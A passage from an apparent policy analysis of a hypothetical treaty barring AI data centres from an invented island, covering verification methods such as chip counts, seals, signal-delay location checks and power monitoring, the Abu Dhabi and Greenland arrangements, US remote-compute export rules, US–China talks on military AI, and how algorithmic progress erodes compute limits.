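Once the host has declared a site, inspectors can compare the chips there with a register. The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to list every chip above the 16-chip limit and requires an updated list at least every 90 days. It suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site from an international airport within 12 hours. Counting chips is cheap and needs no new technology, but it shows only what was there on the day of the inspection.

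Cameras and seals can monitor a data centre between inspectors' visits. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a cabinet, and a camera can record people adding chips or changing the cables between them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. Nuclear inspectors mostly want to know whether material has moved. Inspectors could use cameras in a data centre to check whether chips have moved, but chips can be switched to forbidden work without being moved.

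Inspectors also need access to undeclared sites. Under the MIRI draft, a country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, which an executive council would have to approve. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and both would have to consent before it acted. This seems to let either country block an inspection of itself, much as Poland could block findings against North Vietnam in Laos. An alternative version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoids this problem by having a 15-member council approve such inspections by majority vote. A and B could copy this only if they brought in other states. Otherwise, each would need its own right to inspect, as in Antarctica.

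The time a chip takes to answer a message can also help to prove its location. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server sends a chip a message and receives the answer one millisecond later, the signal has travelled at most about 200 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within about 100 kilometres of the server. It may well be closer, because cables bend and equipment adds delay.

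Suppose B has a trusted server in a city in A, 400 kilometres from the island. A chip that responds within one millisecond must be within 100 kilometres of the server, and therefore at least 300 kilometres from the island. If the response takes five milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 500 kilometres of the server, including on the island, so the test can't show that the chip is elsewhere. B would need a trusted server near each of A's declared data centres.

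The answer also has to come from the right chip, so each chip would sign its answers with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could make a different device answer in its place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a powerful state. By December 2025 Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, had built software that uses signal delay to estimate a chip's location, but customers would choose whether to install it.

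Even a perfect version of the method would show B only that A's declared chips were outside the zone. Undeclared chips would not respond, so B still could not be sure the zone was empty. The method would help much only if A also declared all its chips at home, which the island treaty does not require.

### What the chips are computing

The simplest way to learn what a chip is doing is to read the code it runs. This needs no new technology, but the code and the model may be among a government's or company's most valuable secrets. Much of the research on verification is therefore about ways to check the work without revealing it.

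One method is for inspectors to repeat part of a model's training. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and settings. Inspectors choose an interval, rerun the training from the copy at its start, and check that the result matches the next copy. They would do this in a separate data centre that both sides trusted not to leak anything. Building one would be difficult, because a government would also have to trust the foreign companies that supplied the centre's chips.

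Repeating the declared work shows that it took place. To show that nothing else did, the operator has to account for nearly all of the chips' time. At the rate used in the table, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours (one chip working for an hour). The island's 6,700 chips provide 4.8 million chip-hours in 30 days, so a forbidden run would need less than 6 per cent of them. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, and that a run might involve 50 per cent more operations than an honest operator reported. On the island, an operator could hide several forbidden runs within a discrepancy of that size.

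Another method limits the flow of data between chips. In a large training run, groups of chips work on different data and repeatedly share corrections to the model, which requires very fast connections. A finished model can answer questions with much less traffic between groups. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast cables inside each group and slow ones between them. They could check the cables without seeing any code. However, the slow connections might also prevent legitimate work with images and video.

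This would make it hard to combine the groups for one large training run, but each could still train a model by itself. At the same rate as before, 128 chips would reach 10^24 operations in about three months. Military models can also be much smaller. An engineer can train one to recognise ships in photographs on a handful of chips.

Inspectors could also measure how much electricity the chips use, which tends to vary with the kind of work. An operator could disguise training with a modest loss of speed. To make this harder, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors first read the code while the chips do approved work, and record how much power the chips draw. The inspectors would then need to see the code again only if the readings changed.

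A more ambitious approach would seal each chip or server in a box with a simpler processor that monitored its work. Tampering with the box would disable the chip. A and B would have to examine the design together, since each would worry that the other had built in a secret way around it.

Scher and Thiergart estimate how long it would take to design and introduce many of these checks:

| Check | Estimated time | Technical innovation needed? |
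|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Under 1 year | No |
| Counting chips on site | Under 1 year | No |
| Satellite and infrared images | Under 1 year | No |
| Limits on data between groups of chips | Under 1 year | No |
| Joint checks at a data centre's gates | Under 2 years | No |
| Comparing power use with approved work | Under 2 years | No |
| Location by signal delay | 2–4 years | No |
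| Repeating part of the declared work | 1–5 years | Yes |
| Sealed monitoring devices | 2–5 years | Yes |

They have little confidence in most of these figures, and they assume a political effort comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. A treaty over one island would be unlikely to prompt such an effort, but A and B would have one or two data centres to equip instead of thousands.

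Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technical methods. They think states could eventually build several independent layers of checks, so that a violator would have to defeat all of them. But in July 2025 they wrote that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested, and that a violator could probably evade the layers based on chips or attached devices until researchers made substantial progress. Scher and colleagues wrote later that year that they knew of no significant progress towards secure monitoring on the chips themselves since a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop.

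In the meantime, the MIRI draft would require an operator to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot determine, until they can. It is easy to verify that chips are off, but on the island this rule would let B shut down a civilian data centre by claiming that it was still unsure. The treaty would need to specify what evidence is enough.

### People who know

Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. These three layers are the closest to ready because governments already know how to use them. The defection that exposed part of Iraq's hidden weapons work is a partial precedent.

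Staff can also reveal a project's purpose, which is the hardest thing to learn from the chips. A technician may know that the customer for a "shipping model" is A's navy. The treaty could require the host to let B interview staff in private, and either power could offer a reward and a safe home to anyone who reported a violation.

Whether insiders would reveal a violation depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. A data centre run by islanders would have guards, electricians and cleaners who might talk. If A flew in a dozen officers and housed them together, B might hear nothing. B should therefore treat a lack of reports as weaker evidence of compliance than camera footage that shows no new chips.

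The MIRI draft relies on interviews even more heavily, because it also bans some research. It suggests that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the necessary skills, so governments could keep track of where they work. Scher still calls verifying this ban one of the plan's weak points, since an engineer can think of a better training method away from work without any inspector knowing.

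### Work done elsewhere

B could still be deceived even if all these checks succeeded, because an engineer on the island can use a laptop to rent a hundred thousand chips in A. The instructions and results use little bandwidth, and encryption hides their content. Someone monitoring the island's data cables might learn that the engineer was connected to a cloud computing company, but not what the work was for.

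The cloud company knows more about a customer than the island's inspectors can, because it has the customer's payment details and a record of how many chips the customer used. A and B could each require their own companies to identify customers on the island and report large orders. But if A's military were the customer, B would be relying on A to report its own military.

A worldwide agreement largely avoids this difficulty because inspectors can monitor the rented chips wherever they are. Scher and colleagues would even let countries outside their agreement rent chips in member countries, as long as inspectors watched those chips, although they say members could ban such rentals if necessary. Their ban on research also covers a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and all three countries would be responsible for stopping the work. The island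 treaty could hold A responsible in the same way, but B would have no right to inspect the chips in A that held the evidence.

A finished model creates a different problem, because it is easy to move and can run on little hardware. Meta's Llama 70B, which anyone can download, consists of 70 billion numbers. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive or downloads in about three hours over an ordinary broadband connection. A server with eight H100s can run the model, and the MIRI draft would leave twice that much hardware unmonitored.

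The draft accepts this gap on the view that the models of August 2025 were not capable of greatly speeding up the creation of superintelligence. According to the draft, nobody can prevent people from using models that developers have already released, and it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work.

A and B have a different worry, because a model far short of superintelligence could pick targets for a missile battery or drones. If A trained such a model at home and sent it to the island, it would break the ban on military AI work there without needing a large data centre on the island. B might find the missile battery or the drones and could treat those as the violation. If the model only analysed pictures for officers in A, B might have no visible equipment to find.

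### Purpose or capacity

The island treaty's ban on military work depends on the purpose of the work, but its 10-megawatt limit applies to everyone's capacity, whatever they use it for.

The rule based on purpose is closer to what A and B fear, but much harder to apply. Scher calls AI "very dual-use", since a more powerful system is also a more dangerous one. Inspectors who could see the training data would have some evidence of a model's purpose, because thousands of labelled pictures of one country's warships would be hard to explain as civilian research. But a customer could still put a civilian model to military use after the inspectors had left, as can happen with the satellite images received on Svalbard.

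A rule on computing capacity avoids this problem, because a number leaves less room for argument than a word such as "dangerous" or "military". The MIRI draft says that limiting what models can do would be preferable, but that nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it, so it limits the amount of computation instead. It cites as a precedent the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

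The disadvantage is that the limit also binds civilians. With a limit of 16 chips, the island's university could not train a language model for the local dialect if that took a few dozen. Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and other work that officials considered safe. Someone would still have to judge purposes, but this would be easier than under a simple ban on military work, where B would first have to discover a suspicious project. A hospital that wanted an exception would have to describe its project and open it to inspectors.

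A strict limit would also do the island less harm because chips are easy to rent abroad. If the treaty let islanders rent computing power for approved civilian projects, the hospital could train its model in another country and run it at home on a few chips. The island would lose the jobs and income from a data centre, but it could still use AI.

But a limit on capacity would miss small military models, so A and B would probably still want a ban on military work. They could make that ban easier to check by banning AI data centres from military sites. Scher and Thiergart recommend this even for a worldwide agreement, because putting data centres on military sites could make verification much harder. If a government refused to let a rival's inspectors into a base, the rival could not tell whether the government was protecting other military secrets or hiding a breach.

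The MIRI draft advises governments to keep AI chips apart from other computers where they can. The START I treaty of 1991 similarly kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites, so that neither side had to work out which rockets were weapons. Separation would also let the host switch off AI chips without cutting off access to hospital records.

Many military and intelligence agencies already have large data centres. The draft would allow lighter checks there, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreigners, although it acknowledges that other members might find this unfair. The island could start with a stricter rule that bans AI data centres at coastguard stations and all other armed posts. The rule could not cover the small chips inside a drone or a radar, which have to go wherever the equipment goes.

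### Which ban could be checked now

A treaty could bar four things from a territory, but today A and B could reliably check only for AI equipment, and only in large quantities. With the host's cooperation, they could use port inspections, electricity meters, chip counts and cameras to establish within months whether anyone was exceeding a 10-megawatt limit on AI equipment. A limit of 1,000 chips might also be workable on a small island, though inspectors would need the right to enter any building. If the limit were 16 chips, inspectors would depend largely on informers.

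Inspectors could partly verify a ban on training. By reading code and limiting the connections between chips, they could make it very difficult to use a declared data centre for a large training run. They could not rule out a small run in an undeclared room, or further training of an existing model, which often takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it originally.

The host could use company registers, work permits and tax records to keep out a rival's companies and armed forces, and B could ask to see the records. They would probably reveal an office staffed by A, but would be much less likely to reveal a local firm that secretly worked for A, or an engineer who worked from home for one of A's companies.

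A ban on using AI models would be nearly impossible to verify. Inspectors might catch A's army running a model in a declared data centre, but not an officer using a single server or a connection to computers abroad. Checking even the narrower ban on military use would depend mostly on whistleblowers and intelligence.

A and B could respond by banning only what they can check. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which were difficult to detect. A comparable treaty for the island would limit the number of chips, require notice of every shipment and keep AI data centres out of armed posts. It would prevent either power from building a large AI site there, but an officer with one server could still run a targeting model trained in his or her home country.

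## Territories closed to a rival's AI today, and what the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have not agreed to ban large AI data centres from any territory, though inspectors could probably police such a ban in a small one. Washington has instead arranged with friendly governments to keep China out of particular places while American companies or forces stay. These exclusions are one-sided, since China has signed nothing. The clearest examples are an AI campus in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the island of Greenland. Since November 2026, American export rules have also limited how much computing power Chinese companies can rent in data centres anywhere in the world.

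### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, during a visit by President Donald Trump, the UAE and the United States announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, 500 times the limit on the invented island. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that this would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*. The previous US administration had planned to cap the UAE's chip purchases as part of an effort to keep advanced chips from China. Under the campus agreement, the United States offered to lift the cap in return for controls.

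Some of those controls limit who may run the site. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the US government would have to approve the operator and the cloud company of any data centre in the UAE with advanced American chips. He gave Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon as examples. Both governments also promised to prevent the "diversion" of chips, meaning their resale or transfer to a country that may not buy them.

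Outsiders know much less about how anyone checks this. Hussain (2026), in *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, describes a preliminary agreement to export about 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips to the UAE each year, and working groups that the two governments were setting up to monitor the partnership. He proposes making location trackers part of the terms, having the UAE report on the chips after each shipment, and making later shipments depend on its record. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had already hidden trackers in some chip shipments they thought might be diverted. Hussain also notes that the UAE has the Gulf's only export control system for dual-use goods, so its officials could stop a shipment at the port.

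David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that inspection would be easy because AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase". He was right about whole server cabinets but less so about individual chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that smugglers can carry a standalone H100 or H200, while some larger processors are much harder to steal.

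The arrangement excludes China from the campus more than from the country as a whole. Robert Mogielnicki of the Arab Gulf States Institute told The National that the UAE had kept its most advanced technology partnerships for American companies, but that Chinese firms were still interested in the region and had attractive products. A Chinese company barred from the campus could therefore still sell software to an Emirati ministry.

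Deliveries began on a much smaller scale than planned. In November 2025 the US government authorised G42, the Abu Dhabi company behind the campus, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The campus's first 200 megawatts were due to open in 2026. In August 2026, Brookings still described what the Gulf agreements would do "if realized".

### Greenland

Greenland is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, and Trump spent much of 2025 threatening to take it over. In January 2026 he and the secretary general of NATO announced the framework of an agreement instead. NATO said the agreement was meant to ensure that Russia and China never gained a military or economic foothold on the island. The United States, Denmark and Greenland signed the full agreement on 22 September.

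Under the Greenland agreement, no state outside NATO may set up a military installation on the island, with or without a crew, or keep forces there persistently, as the Associated Press explains in Boston 25 News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump*. The United States may expand its existing base at Pituffik, build at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, and propose further sites. Although the agreement bans non-NATO bases, it does the reverse of demilitarising Greenland because it allows a larger American military presence.

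The economic clauses come closer to a ban on a rival's AI. According to Mondaq's *The Greenland Deal*, Article X bars investors from outside NATO, its partner states and the European Union from controlling or significantly influencing "particularly sensitive" sectors, and from having access to non-public information about those sectors that could threaten national security. The parties can jointly make an exception for a project they consider harmless.

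The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AGREEMENT BETWEEN THE GOVERNMENT OF THE KINGDOM OF DENMARK* does not mention AI or data centres in its definition of these sectors, its preamble, or the articles on its aims and the new bases. But the definition includes critical infrastructure and allows additions, so it would probably cover a large data centre. In that case, a Chinese company could not own one in Greenland, while an American company could build one there and train military models in it.

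The clauses concern investors, however. A Chinese customer that rented chips from a European-owned data centre in Greenland would not obviously break them.

Greenland's parliament approved the agreement in November without opposition. Denmark's approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to none, leaving only a diplomatic note to Washington before the agreement took effect, according to CBS News' *Greenland security deal with U.S. and Denmark OK'd by Danish lawmakers*. The agreement has no end date, and the parties can amend it only by mutual consent, according to The Korea Times' *What is in the US-Greenland-Denmark security deal?* (2026). If Greenland became independent, it would have to stay in NATO.

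Greenland's government is supposed to screen investments in close cooperation with Denmark and in consultation with the United States. It had no screening law when it signed, because it had withdrawn its own proposal for one that spring. Once it has a law, it will be able to reject investors openly because of the country they come from, which Norway cannot easily do on Svalbard.

The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, defended the screening by saying he did not want to wake up and find that China had no soldiers in Greenland but its companies owned the ports and the land. Vzglyad's *Трамп заполучил плацдарм для Третьей мировой* (2026), a Russian commentary that quotes him, presents the agreement as a bridgehead for a third world war and claims that Washington can now ignore Copenhagen on military matters. The claim about Copenhagen is exaggerated, since under the agreement both sides must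 agree on the details of any further base, and disputes go to ministers. The commentary is one columnist's opinion, but a Russian planner could read the agreement accurately and still reach a similar view of the bases.

### Renting chips in a third country

A company can train a model in a foreign data centre without owning the data centre or sending anyone to the country. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them in places such as Malaysia. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department brought a rule into force to close this gap.

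A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. Restricted countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, the rule also covers a centre whose computers train or supply models for such companies. A Chinese firm therefore cannot avoid the rule simply by hiring a Singaporean firm to do the training.

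The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". The department calculates a chip's score by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can perform per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 can perform just under 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores nearly 16,000. The limit therefore equals about 750 H100s, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

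Those 750 H100s would draw a little over one megawatt, about a ninth of what the invented treaty allows a single data centre. Running at half their top speed, they would take about 16 days to perform the 10^24 operations that the MIRI draft treaty forbids. The American rule thus leaves Chinese companies free to train small and medium-sized models abroad, and is meant to stop only the training of large ones.

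The rule also applies to chips installed in data centres years ago. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an owner who starts serving a restricted customer above the limit needs a licence, even if nobody needed one when the chips arrived. Centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The department decides these applications case by case, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

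Companies do most of the checking. Suppliers must ask a data centre who its customers are and who owns them. If the centre will not answer, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. This partly fills a gap in the island treaty, whose inspectors could not see what an islander was renting abroad. The United States can demand the information because it controls the chips, so it does not need a treaty with the host or permission from China. It can also threaten import restrictions against a country that tolerates evasion.

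But the checks depend on paperwork, and a front company with convincing owners could pass them. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips at each of three unconnected sites. The island treaty would similarly allow two 9-megawatt halls side by side. The rule also cannot cover chips made without American technology, and China is trying hard to produce its own.

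### Whether shutting out one side lasts longer

One-sided exclusion is easier to begin than mutual exclusion because the rivals do not have to trust each other or even talk. The excluding power needs only the host's cooperation, which it can often buy.

The formula for compliance then applies to the host. The UAE would be cheating if it took American chips and secretly let Chinese engineers use them. Yearly deliveries are a good deterrent because the United States can stop them. But the UAE would keep the chips it already had after a quarrel, and each delivery adds to that stock. A violator that keeps part of its gain has less to fear from punishment, so American leverage could weaken as the campus fills up, though the chips will age and the American operators could leave.

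The host also gains leverage. Brookings warns that if much of American AI came to depend on sites abroad, host governments could exploit that dependence in a dispute, and moving the work elsewhere would be slow and expensive. A host's laws might also let it force a company to hand over data or change how it operates. The UAE could one day demand more in return for keeping Chinese companies away from the campus, or stop doing so.

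Greenland is the most encouraging precedent. The 1951 defence agreement has lasted 75 years, and the Soviet Union never gained a base there. Denmark was a founding member of NATO and had its own reasons to keep Soviet forces out, so the agreement rarely required it to do anything it disliked. The most serious recent threat to Danish rule came from the United States, which was supposed to be protecting the island. A host that relies on one power to keep out another has nobody obvious to turn to if its protector wants the territory for itself.

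The excluded power also has no promise to keep. In the payoff table for the invented island, B loses 6 if A has a site there and B does not. B could reduce the loss to 4 by moving in as well, but under a one-sided exclusion the host turns it away. B might then offer the host a better deal, or it might attack the site. If an attack would permanently disable A's site and B would lose less than 6 from retaliation, B would be better off attacking. Under a mutual exclusion, there would be no site to attack, and neither power would lose anything.

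Data centres make easy targets. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, in response to an American military operation against Iran. Brookings reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence work.

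Iran was already at war with the United States, so it might have struck American property whatever treaties it had signed. The buildings it hit were also commercial cloud facilities, not part of an arrangement to exclude anyone. The strikes are therefore better evidence of how vulnerable data centres are than of how exclusions end. An attacker can take a whole site offline by disabling its cooling system or transformers, without destroying the chips. Owners can build underground or buy air defences, but Brookings doubts that these would reliably stop a long campaign by cheap drones. It adds that no agreement with a host can guarantee a site's physical safety.

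China is very unlikely to bomb a campus in Abu Dhabi in peacetime, because it has less drastic options, such as courting the host, building at home or closing other territories to American companies. While the powers are at peace, a one-sided exclusion will therefore probably outlast a mutual one, because it can survive complete distrust between them and a strong state has a daily interest in enforcing it. In a war, however, it gives the excluded power a target, and it does nothing to reassure that power beforehand. If A and B both want to stop worrying about the island, closing it to B alone will not achieve that, however long the closure lasts.

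### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have reached some understandings on AI, all about how to use or manage it. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments' accounts of the meeting. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a conference in Spain endorsed a non-binding declaration on military AI, but the United States and China both declined.

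That September, after Trump and Xi met, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. In a statement a day later, China called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Two rivals could use such a channel to raise complaints about a restricted zone before deciding whether to retaliate, but the United States and China have not agreed on any such zone.

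Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

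Bessent described the understanding in more than one way. At one point he said that humans should take part in "any" military decision AI makes, and at another that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. Ship defences that fire automatically at an incoming missile would violate the first, broader version but not the second.

China gave yet another account. According to Profil's *США и Китай договорились не допускать автономного применения ИИ в военных операциях*, a Russian report, Beijing's official summary called on the two countries to communicate more, prevent AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. Profil concludes that China publicly endorsed the general principle but not necessarily the military limits that Bessent described. A government could accept China's wording and still give its weapons considerable autonomy, provided it could switch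 them off.

No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent left it unclear whether the leaders had agreed on a written mechanism or a timetable for more talks, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI*. Neither government has published any means of verification, and it is hard to imagine a simple one, because a weapon's software determines whether it waits for an officer's approval. An army can change that software overnight without altering anything a satellite or a visiting inspector would notice.

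Even honest compliance might not achieve much, because an officer who approves every target within two seconds is still "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on AI recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

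Downs judges an agreement's depth by how far it changes what states would have done anyway, and by that measure this one is shallow. Neither leader is likely to have wanted a machine to start a war by itself. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the United States had meanwhile announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. Shallow agreements can still be useful, and this one may have made each side a little less afraid of what the other was planning. But that benefit depends on each side believing the other, and they have not yet published matching descriptions of what they agreed.

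Bessent distinguished the understanding from the competition over AI, in which he said the United States "must stay ahead". His department had helped write the rule on renting chips, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but also said that whoever won in AI would win altogether.

The understanding would apply to the invented island as it does everywhere else. A could install a model there to choose targets across the strait without breaking its commitment to B, as long as an officer approved each attack.

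## Whether the agreement could survive technical change

The US Commerce Department's limit on the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad suits the chips and training methods of 2026. Engineers keep finding ways to train models with less computation, so the same limit will allow more capable models each year. The invented island's 10-megawatt limit would have this problem too. Whatever limit A and B chose, the island could also become far more useful for AI than it was when they signed, and a promise that once required little sacrifice would become hard to keep.

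### A limit that stops less each year

Researchers usually express progress in training methods as the factor by which the computation needed for a given capability falls each year. If training a model took 3,000 chips last year and training an equally capable one takes 1,000 for the same length of time this year, the factor is 3. The gain can come from better algorithms or better training data.

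Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3, from a 2024 study. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated a factor of about 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used results from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra computation improves capability when the training recipe stays the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. The three families implied factors of about 4, 5 and 20, and the range including statistical error was 1 to 50.

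Newer work has not narrowed this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its figure by tracking the least computation that any model has needed at each level of capability, but the result depends on how the author weighted each level. At the other end, Gundlach estimates 1.6 in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, but with data and model size held fixed, which may leave out much of the gain from better data. *The Price of Progress* (2025) suggests about 3, based on the falling price of running models, not the cost of training them.

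Suppose a training job needs a site of P megawatts today, and that requirement falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it needs P ÷ r^t megawatts. A job that needs 30 megawatts today would need 10 after a year if r is 3, or 5 if r is 6. In either case, the island's limit would no longer stop it.

| Yearly factor | Site needed in a year for a 30-megawatt job | Time until that job fits within 10 megawatts | Time until a 300-megawatt job fits |
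|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 19 megawatts | 2 years 4 months | 7 years 3 months |
| 3 | 10 megawatts | 1 year | 3 years 1 month |
| 6 | 5 megawatts | 7 months | 1 year 11 months |
| 10 | 3 megawatts | 6 months | 1 year 6 months |
| 60 | 0.5 megawatts | 3 months | 10 months |

A limit set at a thirtieth of what a dangerous task needs lasts only about three times as long as one set at a third, even though its safety margin is ten times as wide.

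These figures assume that the job takes the same time, on the same chips, running at the same share of their top speed. Even without better methods, an operator could use less power by taking longer, because a job that takes 30 megawatts for one month takes 10 megawatts for three. Newer chips also tend to do more work per watt, so a limit measured in electricity would become outdated sooner than the table suggests. A limit on total computation, like the one in the MIRI draft, would avoid both problems, but inspectors would then have to check what the chips had done, not just how much power they could draw.

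A small site may benefit less from new methods than a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow. They were the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage over an older design rose from about 6-fold to 26-fold when researchers made a very small run 30 times larger. If the pattern holds at larger scales, methods will improve more slowly for a 10-megawatt site than for the biggest data centres, but the experiments were far smaller than anything either would run.

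A could also use distillation, in which engineers train a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and took 3 per cent of the computation. A could train the large model at home, where the treaty sets no limit, and use the island only for distillation, which takes much less computation.

How much this matters depends on what A and B fear. A model that can recognise a missile battery in a photograph will be as useful to a gunner next year as it is today, even if much better models exist by then. The limit therefore becomes less effective against such uses over time. It remains more effective if A and B fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and better methods help large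 sites at least as much as small ones. A site held to 10 megawatts would therefore keep falling behind the leaders, even as its own models improved.

Better methods could also make it easier to spread one training run over several sites, such as the two 9-megawatt halls that the island treaty would allow. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests governments could respond by capping the memory of small clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic, though he expects a competent adversary might be able to disguise the traffic. On the island, it would be simpler to apply the limit to all sites combined.

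Barnett thinks states could recover from a failure of hardware monitoring, but that progress in training methods is almost impossible to reverse. He also sees no clear warning sign before the point of no return. If A and B waited for proof that a 10-megawatt site had become dangerous, that proof might be a dangerous model someone had already trained. Nobody yet knows how to verify that a state has deleted every copy of a model.

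### When the island becomes worth more

For most AI work, a territory matters only if it has something that a developer cannot easily get elsewhere. Many countries have cheap electricity, land and cold water for cooling. Good data cables matter most for services that have to respond quickly, and companies can lay more cables. Chip factories and sites close to a military front are much harder to replace.

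Taiwan is the clearest case, because it produces most of the world's AI chips. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so a power that lost access to Taiwan's factories could not replace them quickly. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by their agreement and accept inspections without signing, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a ban on AI development in Taiwan would not make the island less valuable to either rival, since the chips are exported and used elsewhere. An agreement would have to cover who controlled the factories and who could buy from them.

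Near a front, a territory's military value can change within days. A and B might have ignored the island for twenty years, but if they began fighting within drone range of it, each would want sensors and control stations there. No review procedure could respond that quickly. The treaty would survive only if each still feared the other's presence more than it wanted a presence of its own.

The effect of electricity needs is more debatable. More efficient training should make it easier for a power to build outside the zone, because a job that needs a third as much electricity fits in more places, and a power that can build elsewhere has less reason to break into the zone. But developers have used such savings to train larger models, and their demand for electricity has kept growing. If electricity ran short in A while the island had a large surplus, the site could become valuable to A even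 though each job needed less. In the payoff table for the island, raising the value of a site by 2 was enough to make both powers want to move in, whatever the other did.

Cheap electricity alone is unlikely to destroy the agreement. Power stations take years to build and everyone can see them, so A and B would have time to renegotiate. The host could also lay cables and sell its surplus electricity to both of them on equal terms. Each would then get much of what the island had to offer without putting a data centre there, though B would have to trust the host not to cut the supply in a crisis.

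### Revision by consent

Rivals can revise a zone's rules without breaking them, as they did for the Turkish Straits. The Lausanne rules of 1923 demilitarised both shores, and Britain, France, Italy and Japan promised to meet any threat to the waterway by whatever means the League of Nations council chose. By 1936 Japan had left the League and Italy was under League sanctions, so the promise offered little protection. In April, a month after German troops entered the Rhineland, Turkey asked the other signatories for new rules. The Montreux convention, signed on 20 July, let Turkey fortify the Straits. It kept merchant ships' right of passage in peacetime, and limited the tonnage of warships that outside states could send into the Black Sea and how long they could stay.

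The Straits failed as a demilitarised zone after 13 years, but the limits on outside navies have lasted for 90. In February 2022 Turkey relied on the convention to stop Russian and Ukrainian warships from passing through, except those returning to their bases. Lippert scores Lausanne as a full success, which is fair if the aim was to keep rival fleets from threatening each other through the Straits, but not if it was to keep guns off the shores.

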